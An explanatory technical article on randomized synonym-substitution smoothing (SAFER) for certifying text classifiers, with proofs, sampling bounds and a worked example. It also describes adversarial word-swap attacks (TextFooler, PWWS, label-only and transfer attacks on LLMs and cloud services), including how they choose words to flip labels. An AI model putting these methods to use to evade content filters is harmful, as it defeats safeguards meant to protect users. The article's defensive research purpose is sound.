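# Random synonym substitution smoothing for text classifiers

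## How do synonym swaps fool a text classifier, and what would a proof against them say?

Random synonym substitution smoothing is a technique for making a text classifier's answer provably stable when someone replaces words with synonyms. A text classifier is a program that assigns a text one label from a fixed list, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. The technique makes many copies of the text, swaps words in each copy at random for near-synonyms, runs an existing classifier on all the copies and returns the most common label. One can then use the size of the majority, and how much the lists of near-synonyms overlap, to work out whether any rewording within fixed rules could change that label. *SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) proposed the technique after researchers had spent a few years documenting that synonym swaps could change classifiers' labels.

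Replacing one word with a synonym can change a classifier's label. In *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation*, Huang, Stanforth and colleagues (2019) describe a classifier that correctly labelled this line from a film review as positive: "it's the kind of pigeonhole-resisting romp that hollywood too rarely provides". When "gives" replaced "provides", the label became negative. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) describe a review whose writer had "finally found a movie worse than" some other film. It was correctly labelled negative, but the label became positive when "discovered" replaced "found". Neither swap changes anything a person would use to judge the film. Spammers and others who need to get text past an automatic filter have a reason to look for more such swaps.

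### The attack, stated exactly

An attacker of this kind needs a list of acceptable replacements for each word. A thesaurus can supply one, but much of the research uses word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers, often 300 of them, which a program computes for a word from the contexts in which it appears across a large body of text. Words that people use in similar ways get vectors that point in similar directions, and the usual measure of this is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors u and v:

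cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator multiplies the vectors entry by entry and adds up the products, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. Vectors pointing the same way score 1, and vectors at right angles score 0. For the toy vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3), the sum is 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Researchers typically count two words as synonyms if their similarity is above a cut-off such as 0.7 or 0.8. A flaw of plain word vectors is that "good" and "bad" lie close together, because they appear in much the same sentences. The usual remedy, counter-fitting, adjusts the vectors beforehand to move known synonyms closer together and known antonyms further apart.

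Now write a text of L words as X = x₁, …, x_L, and let f be the base classifier, the ordinary model that assigns a label to one text. Each word x has a synonym set S_x, which holds the words the attacker may put in its place and also x itself. The attacker may change at most R words. The texts within reach are then

S_X = { X′ : x′ᵢ ∈ S_xᵢ for every i, and x′ᵢ ≠ xᵢ for at most R positions i }

and the attack succeeds if S_X contains a text X′ with f(X′) ≠ f(X). This is the formulation of Ye and colleagues, who mostly set R = L, so that every word may change at once. *S-GBT* (2026), a recent paper on certification, still defines the attack in the same way, without a cap on the number of swaps. The attacker cannot add words, delete them or reorder them.

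The problem is hard because S_X can be very large. Suppose a sentence has 20 words with five options for each, including the original. If the attacker may change at most three words, there are 76,081 candidate texts, and a computer can try them all. If all 20 may change, there are 5²⁰, or about 95 trillion, and checking them at a thousand texts a second would take about 3,000 years. For the longer film reviews in IMDB, a standard collection of 50,000 used throughout this field, Jia and colleagues put the median number of variants at 10³¹ and the maximum at 10²⁷¹.

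### Programs that search for the swap

An attacker needs only one text that fools the classifier, and greedy search is surprisingly good at finding one. The best-known program is TextFooler, which Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Is BERT Really Robust?* for an attacker who can submit texts to the classifier and read its labels and confidence scores but can't see inside it. TextFooler first ranks the words by how far deleting each one moves the score of the correct label, leaving out stop words such as "the" and "when". Then, for each word in order of importance, it takes up to 50 neighbours with a cosine similarity above 0.7. It drops those that are a different part of speech and those that change the meaning of the whole sentence too much according to a separate sentence-comparison model. If any of the remaining candidates flip the label, TextFooler picks the one that best preserves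 the meaning and stops. Otherwise, it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word.

*Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples through Probability Weighted Word Saliency* (Ren, Deng and colleagues, 2019) introduced an attack called PWWS. It takes synonyms from WordNet, a hand-made lexical database, and also swaps names of people and places for others of the same type. For each word, PWWS finds the replacement that most lowers the probability of the correct label. It then ranks the words by that drop multiplied by a weight that grows with the word's saliency, which is how much the probability falls when the word becomes an unknown token. It makes the replacements in this order, highest score first, until the predicted label changes. On IMDB, the attack reduced a small convolutional network's accuracy from 86.55% to 5.50% while replacing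 under 4% of the words.

Larger networks held up only somewhat better. BERT, a language model from Google, was the standard starting point for text classifiers around 2020. Ye and colleagues trained it on IMDB, where it labelled 91% of reviews correctly, but TextFooler cut its accuracy to 20.1%. Jin and colleagues had cut it to 13.6% in their own test, changing about 6% of the words in a review and querying the model about 1,100 times per review.

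Synonym swaps fool a classifier mostly because the attacker carefully chooses which words to replace. When Jin and colleagues had TextFooler choose those words at random in short movie reviews, while replacing the same share of words, BERT was still 68.3% accurate, compared with 11.5% under the full attack. A classifier can thus handle most rewordings of a text and still fail on a few, and smoothing exploits this.

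The swaps don't always preserve meaning. When Jin and colleagues tested 100 short film reviews, human judges gave the original and the altered text the same label in 92% of cases. One of TextFooler's failures turned "shows the ransom money" into "testify the ransom money". In one of the successful attacks that Ren and colleagues print, replacing "funny" with "laughable" changed a review's label from positive to negative, but many human readers would have changed the label too. In their other example, replacing "nuclear" with "atomic" moved a news item from science to world news. This is stronger evidence against the classifier, because the two words mean nearly the same thing.

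All these classifiers are small by present standards. Large language models also lose accuracy when words are replaced with synonyms, but much less in the tests so far. *Same Meaning, Different Scores* (Kostić, Fallon and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to reword test questions with synonyms and gave both versions to 23 models from 2025 and earlier. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many school and university subjects, accuracy fell by 7.72 percentage points on average, and GPT-5-mini fell from 80.0% to 70.7%. The rewording itself probably caused some of that drop, because it also changed the answer options. In one question about the psychologist Abraham Maslow, "Hierarchy of needs" became "Ladder of necessities", which is not the technical term. The reading-comprehension test SQuAD gives cleaner evidence because the rewording had to leave the answer in the passage unchanged.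 Every model but the smallest still lost between 2 and 6 points on exact answers.

Nobody in that experiment searched for the most damaging wording. Attack programs, which do, have had less consistent results. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), texts altered by TextFooler lowered GPT-4o's performance at judging which long answers people prefer by only about 3%. But attack programs have also improved. Guo, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *LBA*, wrote one that needs only the target's label, not its confidence scores, and it beat earlier attacks of that type on six models, including LLaMA 2 and GPT-4o. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEP-Attack*, went further and used stand-in models to compose the altered texts, so they didn't query the target until they submitted the finished text. They tested this attack on language models and on commercial services from Google Cloud and Alibaba Cloud.

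### Surviving an attack versus having a proof

A classifier that keeps its label when attacked by TextFooler may still be vulnerable, because a better search might find a swap that TextFooler missed. For example, Huang and colleagues found the swap of "provides" for "gives" in a sentence whose label HotFlip had failed to change. HotFlip is an attack that uses the network's gradients to choose replacements, whereas Huang and colleagues tried every permitted variant of the sentence. They could do this because their sentences were short and they allowed at most three changes, so no sentence had more than 5,136 variants.

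A failed attack is weaker evidence of robustness when there are more candidates to search. Huang and colleagues tested synonym swaps on a model they had trained on HotFlip's own output. HotFlip missed very little, as 76.8% of sentences kept the right label under HotFlip and 74.6% did under exhaustive search. They then ran the same comparison with typing errors, which can give one sentence more than 1.4 million variants. This time 74.9% kept the right label under HotFlip, but only 25.8% did under exhaustive search. Film reviews can have 10³¹ variants, far too many to check by hand or by brute force.

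The alternative is a certificate: a proof, for one particular text X, that f(X′) = f(X) for every X′ in S_X. It covers attack programs that nobody has written yet, so long as they keep to the listed synonyms. The two kinds of evidence lead to two different scores. Empirical accuracy under attack is the share of test texts still classified correctly after a given program has run. Certified accuracy is the share that the classifier gets right and for which a certificate exists. The figure one would really like, the share of texts that no permitted swap can break, sits between them:

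certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical accuracy under attack

The left-hand gap exists because a certification method may fail to find a proof for a text that is safe. Both gaps can be wide. Jia and colleagues trained a convolutional network on IMDB with extra, randomly reworded reviews. They attacked it with a genetic algorithm, based on the one in *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (2018), that keeps a population of altered texts and repeatedly mutates and recombines them. The network scored 35.2% under the attack, but they could certify only 0.3%, so its true accuracy against the swaps could be almost anywhere between those figures. For a network they trained specifically for certification, the two figures were 75.0% and 74.2%.

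### From interval bounds to random copies

That second network relied on interval bound propagation (IBP), which Jia and colleagues and Huang and colleagues independently brought to text in 2019. Jia and colleagues take the vectors of all the words in a synonym set and find the lowest and highest value in each coordinate. If the three words in a set have 0.2, 0.5 and −0.1 in some coordinate, the interval is [−0.1, 0.5]. Together the intervals form a box that contains every permitted word, along with a lot of empty space that corresponds to no word. Simple arithmetic then carries the intervals through each layer of the network to the final scores. If the lowest possible score of the correct label still exceeds the highest possible score of every other label, no combination of swaps can change the answer. The whole check takes little more computation than an ordinary run of the network, but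 it needs access to every layer and a bounding formula for each operation. IBP also starts from word vectors, which, as Ye and colleagues point out, rules out models that work on characters or fragments of words, such as BERT. The slack in the boxes accumulates with depth, so even shallow networks need special training before the bounds are useful, and this training lowered the ordinary accuracy of Jia and colleagues' best network by 8 points. *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) reports no usable bound for BERT.

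Randomized smoothing certifies a classifier without analyzing the inside of the network. Lecuyer and colleagues proposed it for images, using mathematics from differential privacy, and *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the tightest form of its guarantee. The method adds random Gaussian noise to an image many times, runs the base classifier on each noisy copy and returns the label with the most votes. If an attacker changes the image slightly, the distribution of noisy copies still overlaps heavily with the old one, so the vote cannot change much. With two labels, if the winner takes a share p of the vote and the noise has standard deviation σ, then no change smaller than r = σ · Φ⁻¹(p) can overturn the result, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. For σ = 0.5 and a 90% majority, r is about 0.64. The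 theorem assumes nothing about the classifier, so it applies to networks of any size. On ImageNet, a photograph dataset that no other certified method of the time could handle, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images against changes of size 0.5, roughly equivalent to moving one pixel value by half its range. Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so it has to be estimated from samples, and the certificate then holds with a chosen high probability rather than with certainty. Gaussian noise cannot be added directly to words, so Ye and colleagues used random synonym swaps for text.

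## How does voting over reworded copies produce a guarantee?

A random swap needs a list to draw from. Ye and colleagues give every word x a perturbation set P_x, which holds x itself and words close to it in meaning, and which is usually larger than the attacker's synonym set S_x. To make a reworded copy of a text X = x₁, …, x_L, the defender goes through it position by position and replaces each xᵢ with a word from P_xᵢ. Every word in the set is equally likely, and the draw at one position has no influence on the draw at another. In symbols, a copy Z = z₁, …, z_L has probability

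Pr(Z) = 1 / (|P_x₁| × |P_x₂| × … × |P_x_L|)

if each zᵢ belongs to P_xᵢ, and probability 0 otherwise. Here |P| is the number of words in P. A word with nothing in its set but itself never changes. A word with 100 entries in its set, the default maximum in the experiments, keeps its original form in only one copy in a hundred, so the copies can end up quite far from the original wording.

The vote share g(X, c) is the probability that the base classifier f gives label c to a randomly reworded copy of X, and the smoothed classifier returns the label with the largest vote share. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier. The base classifier can still be fragile, and may even mislabel X itself, as long as it labels most of the copies correctly.

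Two texts that differ by a few synonyms produce many of the same copies, and the whole proof rests on this. Take the invented two-word text "fine film", with these perturbation sets:

- fine: fine, good, nice, decent
- film: film, movie, picture, flick

The defender can make 16 copies from them. Now suppose the attacker may change "fine" to "good" and "film" to "movie", and that those words have their own sets:

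- good: good, fine, nice, great
- movie: movie, film, flick, feature

"Good movie" also has 16 copies. Nine of them are also copies of "fine film", because the synonym sets for "good" and "fine" share three words, as do the sets for "movie" and "film". If f labels all 16 copies of "fine film" positive, then at least nine of the 16 copies of "good movie" are positive, which is a majority however f labels the other seven. This establishes the result of the vote without running f again. If f had labelled just one copy of "fine film" negative, that copy could be among the nine shared ones. The number of positive copies of "good movie" could then fall to eight, which is a tie, so there would be no proof.

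### The bound on the vote share

For the general case, Ye and colleagues define the overlap of a word x as

q_x = the smallest value of |P_x ∩ P_x′| / |P_x| over all synonyms x′ in S_x

This is the share of x's perturbation set that survives when the attacker picks the synonym whose set differs most. It is 3/4 for "fine" in the example, and 1 for a word that has no synonyms. If the attacker may change at most R words, the defender takes the R smallest overlaps in the text, multiplies them and subtracts the product from 1:

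q_X = 1 − (product of the R smallest overlaps)

q_X is the largest share of the copies that an attacker can replace with new ones, so the defender wants it to be small. The notation is a little unfortunate, because the defender wants the overlaps q_x to be large. For "fine film", q_X is 1 − 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.4375 = 7/16, which matches the count above.

Theorem 1 of Ye and colleagues then states that for every text X′ within the attacker's reach and every label c,

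|g(X′, c) − g(X, c)| ≤ q_X

One can prove it by counting. Let A be the set of all copies that X can produce and A′ the set of all copies that X′ can produce, and suppose for now that each has N members. Every member of A is equally likely, so g(X, c) is the number of members of A that f labels c, divided by N. The same goes for X′ and A′. Copies that belong to both sets add the same amount to both vote shares, so they cancel when one subtracts:

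g(X, c) − g(X′, c) = (a − a′) / N

where a is the number of copies labelled c that only X can produce, and a′ is the number labelled c that only X′ can produce. Since A and A′ are the same size, each has the same number of members outside the other. Call that number m. Both a and a′ lie between 0 and m, so their difference is at most m in either direction, and the two vote shares differ by at most m/N.

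It remains to show that m/N, the share of A that lies outside A′, is at most q_X. A copy belongs to both A and A′ exactly when each of its words belongs to both P_xᵢ and P_x′ᵢ. The share of A that also lies in A′ is therefore the product of |P_xᵢ ∩ P_x′ᵢ| / |P_xᵢ| over all positions i. Each factor is 1 where the attacker left the word alone and at least q_xᵢ where the attacker swapped it. With at most R swaps, the product is at least the product of the R smallest values of q_xᵢ, which is 1 − q_X. So at most a share q_X of A lies outside A′.

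The argument also identifies the rewording that loses the most copies. This rewording takes the R words with the smallest overlaps and replaces each with its least-overlapping synonym. Anyone can construct it from the word lists without running the classifier, and the bound needs only this rewording, however many variants the text has.

Statisticians call m/N the total variation distance between two distributions, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any one event. Blum, Dick and colleagues (2020), in *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images*, compute this distance for noise that shifts every pixel value by a random amount between −r and r. If the attacker moves pixel i by vᵢ, and no pixel by more than 2r, the distance is 1 minus the product of the factors 1 − |vᵢ|/2r. Each factor is the overlap of two intervals,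 just as each factor in the text version is the overlap of two word sets. Lee, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers*, had already used uniform pixel noise as an introductory example and found it a weak choice, because the intervals stop overlapping once the attacker moves a pixel far enough. Word sets have the same weakness. If one word has a synonym whose set shares no words with the word's own set, that overlap is 0, so the product is 0 and q_X is 1, however large the other overlaps are.

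### Where the sets must be equally large

The cancelling step in the proof works only if X and X′ produce equally many copies. Otherwise, a copy in both sets has probability 1/|A| under one text and 1/|A′| under the other, so its two contributions don't cancel. Suppose that P_x holds two words, and that P_x′ holds those two and six more. The formula then gives an overlap of 1, which implies that the vote share cannot change. But three quarters of the copies are new after the swap, and if f labels all of them differently, the vote share could fall from 1 to 0.25.

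Theorem 1 therefore requires that |P_x| = |P_x′| for every word and each of its synonyms. Ye and colleagues meet this condition by drawing the perturbation sets of any two synonyms from the same pool of connected words and cutting both off at the same size. Their appendix also contains a formula for unequal sets, with an extra term that vanishes when the sizes match. A simple fix for other lists is to divide the number of shared words by the size of the larger set instead of by |P_x|, which gives a valid but sometimes unnecessarily loose bound.

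### From vote shares to a label

An attacker doesn't care about vote shares as such, only about which label comes out on top. Let y be the correct label and y_B the runner-up, the label with the largest vote share among the others. After the attack, the share of y is at least g(X, y) − q_X, and no other label has more than g(X, y_B) + q_X. The correct label is sure to stay ahead if the first number exceeds the second, which is the test that Ye and colleagues state as Proposition 1:

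Δ = g(X, y) − g(X, y_B) − 2q_X > 0

The factor of 2 is there because replacing one copy can change the lead by two votes. If one candidate has 60 votes and the other has 40, the lead is 20, but replacing ten of the winner's voters with ten of the loser's makes it a tie. Similarly, each copy the attacker removes may have had the correct label, and its replacement may have the runner-up's. Blum and colleagues prove the same rule for noisy images, showing that the label is safe if the lead is more than twice the total variation distance.

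With two labels, the runner-up's share is whatever the winner leaves over, so g(X, y_B) = 1 − g(X, y). Substituting this gives Δ = 2g(X, y) − 1 − 2q_X, which is positive exactly when

g(X, y) − q_X > 1/2

The correct label must still have a majority after losing the largest share of copies that the attacker can take away. A vote share can't exceed 1, so a text with q_X of one half or more can never pass, even if f gives all its copies the same label. This limit holds for any number of labels, because the lead can't exceed 1 either.

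When there are more than two labels, many researchers still use the simpler test, which requires a majority. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (Voráček, 2024) describes it as common to replace the runner-up's share with its upper limit, 1 minus the winner's share. This leaves only one number to estimate, but it fails to certify some texts that the full test would certify. Suppose product reviews have five possible labels, the vote shares for one review are 0.48, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.07, and q_X is 0.1. The leading label has no majority even before the attack, so the simpler test fails. But Δ is 0.48 − 0.20 − 2 × 0.1 = 0.08, which is positive, so no permitted swap can change the label.

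Δ combines the vote shares, which come from running f on copies of X, with q_X, which comes from the word lists and doesn't depend on f. Neither requires knowing how f works internally, so Ye and colleagues call the method structure-free. They could apply it unchanged to a word-level convolutional network, a character-level one, and BERT. The defender doesn't need confidence scores or gradients either, so the same procedure would work on a model that someone else runs, if it returns labels and the defender can make enough queries. However, a better classifier doesn't change q_X. If q_X is above one half for some text, that text can't be certified with any base classifier.

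### Why vote shares alone allow nothing better

Theorem 2 of Ye and colleagues shows that their bound is the tightest possible given only the two leading vote shares. For any such pair of shares, there is a classifier f* that has exactly those shares on X, and for which some permitted rewording lowers the correct label's share by the full q_X and raises the runner-up's by the same amount. The changes are smaller only where a share would otherwise fall below 0 or rise above 1.

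The construction follows the counting proof. Let X* be the permitted text that has the fewest copies in common with X. The classifier f* gives label y to every copy that only X can produce, and label y_B to every copy that only X* can produce. It divides the shared copies among the labels so that its vote shares on X match those of f. When the attacker switches from X to X*, all the copies that drop out carried the correct label, and all their replacements carry the runner-up's. (This is the case where the correct label's share is at least q_X. The printed proof of that case has an intersection sign where it should have a union sign.) Because f and f* have the same vote shares on X, any stronger guarantee based on those shares would also have to cover f*, and it would be false for f*.

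Ye and colleagues actually reached their bound by looking for this worst classifier. They used a framework from Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2020), in *Black-Box Certification with Randomized Smoothing*, a paper that Ye, Gong and Liu also co-wrote. Write p for the vote share g(X, c). The framework considers every function from texts to numbers between 0 and 1 whose average over the copies of X is p, and finds the lowest average that any of them could have over the copies of X′. The usual tool for minimising under a constraint is a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ that sets a price on violating the constraint. For random word swaps with equally large sets, the resulting lower bound is the maximum over λ ≥ 0 of

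λ(p − q_X) − (1 − q_X) · max(λ − 1, 0)

If p is larger than q_X, this expression rises until λ = 1. After that, its slope is p − 1, which is never positive, so the maximum is p − q_X, the same value as in the counting proof. If p is smaller than q_X, the best choice is λ = 0 and the bound is 0. The counting proof is shorter, but the framework also handles noise that isn't uniform. With Gaussian noise, Zhang and colleagues recover the radius that Cohen and colleagues had proved for images.

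It is hard to see how a trained network would come to resemble f*. A network that labels 93% of the copies of a review positive has no reason to label all the copies it hasn't yet received negative, when they consist of much the same words. So many texts that fail the test are probably safe, and a defender who knew more about f could prove it for some of them. Researchers have tried several kinds of extra information:

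- Lee and colleagues show that one can tighten certificates by using the structure of the base classifier when it is a decision tree. This gives up some of the generality that makes smoothing attractive.

- Ettedgui, Araujo and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing*, keep f closed but collect votes under several kinds of noise. They study uniform noise on a ball around an image, where the standard certificate has to allow for every point outside the ball having the wrong label. Votes from a slightly larger ball would reveal whether that is so. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the correct label's vote share went up with a slightly larger ball for nearly half of the correctly classified images, which suggests that the standard bound was too low for them. With enough noise distributions, Ettedgui and colleagues prove, the certificate can come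 as close as one likes to the true worst case. In their general proof, however, the number of distributions grows exponentially with the number of pixel values.

- Zeng, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]*, hide words at random instead of swapping them. They multiply the deduction from the vote share by a factor β, the share of the affected copies to which f had given the label in question. The reasoning is that the label can't lose votes it never had.

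The last idea would also apply to synonym swaps, but it wouldn't change much for a text with a large majority. If f gave the correct label to 93% of the copies that the attacker can remove, a deduction of 0.145 would shrink to about 0.135.

### Estimating the vote shares

The theorems use exact vote shares, but ten words with 100 options each already produce 10²⁰ copies, too many to classify. Ye and colleagues therefore draw n copies at random, run f on each, and use the observed proportion ĝ(X, c) in place of the true share. They must then allow for the chance that the observed proportions support a guarantee that the true shares would not.

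Their tool is Hoeffding's inequality. For n independent draws, the probability that an observed proportion exceeds the true one by t or more is at most exp(−2nt²), and the same holds for falling short. The estimate of Δ is too optimistic if the correct label's share came out too high or another label's came out too low. There are |Y| labels, so the probability that at least one of these errors reaches t is at most |Y| · exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to a chosen error rate δ and solving for t gives

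t = √( (log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / (2n) )

where the logarithms are natural ones. The winner's share may be too high by t while the runner-up's is too low by t, so the correction to the lead is 2t. With probability at least 1 − δ,

Δ ≥ Δ̂ − 2 · √( (log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / (2n) )

where Δ̂ is the estimate of Δ from the sample. Ye and colleagues issue a certificate only if the right-hand side is above 0. They use n = 5,000 copies and δ = 0.01, which caps the probability of wrongly concluding that Δ is positive for a given text at 1%. With two labels, the sum of the logarithms is 4.605 + 0.693 = 5.298. Dividing by 10,000 and taking the square root gives 0.023, so the correction is about 0.046. With five labels it is about 0.050. The number of labels hardly matters, then, but the number of copies does: with 1,000 copies and two labels the correction would be 0.103, and halving any correction takes four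 times as many copies.

This test is for the true label y, which researchers know when they measure certified accuracy on a benchmark. Someone who runs the classifier on new text doesn't know y and has to test whichever label won the vote. Any label might win, so they must account for both overestimates and underestimates of every label's share, which replaces log|Y| with log(2|Y|). With two labels, the original formula is enough because the shares add up to 1, so an overestimate of one is an underestimate of the other.

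Hoeffding's inequality is simple, but its bound is looser than necessary when the vote is lopsided, because it doesn't account for how much less a proportion near 1 varies from sample to sample than one near one half. Cohen and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues use the Clopper–Pearson interval, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Voráček notes that no deterministic interval with the same coverage is shorter. If 4,650 of 5,000 copies get the correct label, Hoeffding's inequality gives a lower bound of 0.907 on the true share, while a one-sided Clopper–Pearson interval with a 1% error rate gives about 0.921. If all 5,000 get the correct label, the bounds are 0.977 and 0.999.

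A fixed sample size can also waste computation. In work on images the standard is 100,000 noisy copies per picture, and sometimes the first ten already show that a certificate is out of reach. In other cases the sample turns out slightly too small, and the defender would like to draw more copies and test again. The original error rate doesn't cover a second attempt, since each test is another chance to err. Voráček uses confidence sequences, which provide a new interval as copies come in and keep the probability that any of them is ever wrong below δ. The defender can then stop as soon as the result is clear. The intervals are somewhat wider, but the extra width grows extremely slowly with the number of copies.

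### A worked certificate

Consider the invented review "the acting was truly superb", with the labels positive and negative. Suppose "the", "acting" and "was" have no listed synonyms, so that each has a perturbation set of one word and an overlap of 1. "Truly" and "superb" have sets of 100 words. The least similar synonym of "truly" has 95 of those words in its own set, and the least similar synonym of "superb" has 90, so the overlaps are 0.95 and 0.9. The attacker may change every word. Then

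q_X = 1 − 1 × 1 × 1 × 0.95 × 0.9 = 1 − 0.855 = 0.145

The review has 100 × 100 = 10,000 possible copies. Suppose f labels 9,300 of them positive and 700 negative, which makes the vote shares 0.93 and 0.07. The test gives

Δ = 0.93 − 0.07 − 2 × 0.145 = 0.57

One can check this by counting copies. The most damaging pair of swaps replaces 1,450 copies with new ones. At worst, all the removed copies were positive and all the new ones are negative, which leaves 7,850 positive and 2,150 negative. The lead drops from 8,600 to 5,700, or 0.57 of the total, so "positive" still wins. With so few copies, one could run f on all of them. If the defender instead estimated the shares from a sample of 5,000, they would subtract 0.046 from the lead, leaving 0.524.

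With the vote shares held at 0.93 and 0.07, smaller overlaps eventually make the test fail:

| Overlaps of the five words | Words the attacker may change | q_X | Δ | Δ after the sampling correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1, 0.95, 0.9 | 5 | 0.145 | 0.570 | 0.524 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0.8, 0.8 | 5 | 0.360 | 0.140 | 0.094 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 4 | 0.344 | 0.172 | 0.126 |
| 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 5 | 0.410 | 0.041 | −0.005 |
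| 1, 1, 1, 0.75, 0.75 | 5 | 0.438 | −0.015 | −0.061 |

One word with an overlap of 0.9 did no harm, but five such words make the test fail because the losses multiply. Δ itself is positive in that row, so the label is safe, and the certificate fails only because the sample is too small. A defender who had planned for 10,000 copies would have had a correction of 0.033 and obtained a certificate. Using the Clopper–Pearson interval on the original 5,000 copies would also have produced one, since 0.921 − 0.410 is just above one half. If the attacker may change only four of the five words, the fifth overlap drops out of the product and the test passes comfortably.

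Taking more samples cannot make the last row pass. The attacker can replace almost 44% of the copies there, so a vote share of 0.93 could fall to just under one half. Even if the vote shares were known exactly, f would have to label more than 93.75% of the copies positive to pass with those overlaps.

### The procedure

Before any text arrives, the defender fixes the number of copies n, the error rate δ and the number R of words that the attacker may change. The overlaps depend only on the word lists, so the defender can compute q_x for the whole vocabulary in advance. For each text X, the steps are then:

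1. Make n copies of X, replacing each word xᵢ with a word drawn uniformly and independently from P_xᵢ.
2. Run the base classifier f on every copy, and divide the count for each label c by n to get ĝ(X, c).
3. Return the label with the largest share, ŷ, as the smoothed classifier's answer, and note the runner-up's share.
4. Look up the overlaps of the words in X, multiply the R smallest, and subtract the product from 1 to get q_X.
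5. Compute Δ̂ = ĝ(X, ŷ) − (the runner-up's share) − 2q_X.
6. Subtract 2 · √( (log(1/δ) + log|Y|) / (2n) ), using log(2|Y|) in place of log|Y| if there are more than two labels and the true one is unknown.
7. If the result is above 0, issue a certificate for ŷ. Otherwise, return ŷ without one.

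## What does the certificate promise, and what does it leave open?

A certificate covers the smoothed classifier, not the base classifier f, though Ye and colleagues blur this distinction in the printed version of Proposition 1, where they write f(X′) = f(X) = y. Suppose a company certifies its spam filter by voting over 5,000 copies of each message and then, to save computation, runs f only once on each incoming message. The certificates don't apply to that filter. In the worked example above, f mislabelled 700 of the 10,000 copies, and an attacker could send any of those whose words are in the synonym sets.

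### A stable label can be wrong

The test Δ > 0 can certify any label that wins the vote, whether or not it is correct. Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same label a score of 0.75. For film reviews, this could be a program that answers "positive" at random three times out of four. Its vote shares would be 0.75 and 0.25 on every text, so Δ would be 0.5 − 2q_X, and any review with q_X below 0.25 could get a certificate. These certificates would be true, because synonyms can't affect a program that ignores the review, but they would be useless.

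Certified accuracy counts only correct labels, so the program above could not score more than 50% on a test set with equally many positive and negative reviews. In use, however, a user can't tell from a certificate whether the label is correct. Suppose that out of 1,000 texts, a classifier gets 800 right with a certificate, gets 50 wrong with a certificate, and gives no certificate for the other 150. Its certified accuracy is 80%, but a user who sees a certificate can expect the label to be right 94% of the time (800 of 850 cases).

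### Certifying the text that arrives

On a benchmark, researchers certify the original text and ask what an attacker could do to it. A deployed system can't tell whether the text it receives is the original or an attacker's rewording. Cullen and colleagues point out that attacked inputs can get certificates too, so a certificate is not evidence that the text is original. In their view, only the absence of a certificate is reliable information to act on.

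For synonym swaps this is too pessimistic, because a certificate for X′ also protects X. Ye and colleagues assume that the synonym relation is symmetric, so if "movie" is in the synonym set of "film", then "film" is in the synonym set of "movie". An attacker who turned X into X′ changed at most R words, each to a listed synonym. Undoing those changes also takes at most R listed swaps, so X belongs to S_X′. The certificate for X′ covers everything in S_X′, so the smoothed classifier gives X and X′ the same label. The defender doesn't need to know what X was. If the certified label is wrong, it would have been wrong without the attack, unless the attacker changed more than R words or used an unlisted synonym, or the certificate is false.

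Cullen and colleagues concede the equivalent point for images, if the defender knows that the attacker's change is smaller than the certified radius. That radius varies from image to image, but the defender fixes the synonym lists in advance.

Whether the lists are symmetric depends on how they are built. Cosine similarity is the same in both directions, so a cut-off of 0.8 gives symmetric lists. Jia and colleagues instead start from each word's eight nearest neighbours, and word A can be among word B's eight nearest when B is not among A's. They also rule out swaps that make the text much less probable under a language model, so their lists depend on the original sentence, which a deployed system doesn't have. If the lists are asymmetric, a defender can repair the argument by certifying X′ against reversed lists, where each word's set contains the words an attacker could have changed into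 it.

The certificate covers only one swap per word. If the attacker replaces x with x′ and then x′ with x″, and x″ is not in S_x, a certificate for the final text covers the text with x′ but not the original. Two vectors with a similarity of 0.8 are about 37 degrees apart, so two such swaps can cover 74 degrees, which reduces the similarity to 0.28. Jia and colleagues prohibit repeated swaps for this reason. They found that chains of swaps in their own lists connect 19,122 of the 50,000 words in the vocabulary, including "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

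No useful classifier could give the same label to every text in such chains. If it labels "a good film" and "a bad film" differently, the label must change at some swap between them, and no valid certificate can cover that swap. Some texts must therefore remain uncertified, however good the classifier is.

### How many certificates are false?

Sampling error can produce a false certificate. In the experiments of Ye and colleagues, the probability of this was at most δ = 1% for each text. They tested 1,250 IMDB reviews, so one might expect up to about 12 false certificates.

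The likely number of false certificates is smaller, because only a text whose true Δ is zero or negative can get one. If 1,000 of the 1,250 reviews receive certificates, there can't be many more than 250 such texts, so the expected number of false certificates is at most about 2.5. Some of the falsely certified labels will be safe anyway, since a negative Δ means only that the proof fails.

Cohen and colleagues call their measured scores "approximate" certified accuracy because of these errors, though they found the effect negligible at their error rate of 0.1%. A defender who wants a 99% probability that all 1,250 certificates are correct can divide δ by 1,250. The sampling correction depends on δ only through a logarithm, so it grows only a little, from 0.046 to 0.071 with 5,000 copies and two labels.

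### When the vote itself goes wrong

Even a true certificate doesn't guarantee the answer a deployed system gives, because the system votes over a sample of copies, and a close vote can go the wrong way. The certificate allows close votes because it requires only that Δ, the lead guaranteed to remain after the worst permitted rewording, be above zero.

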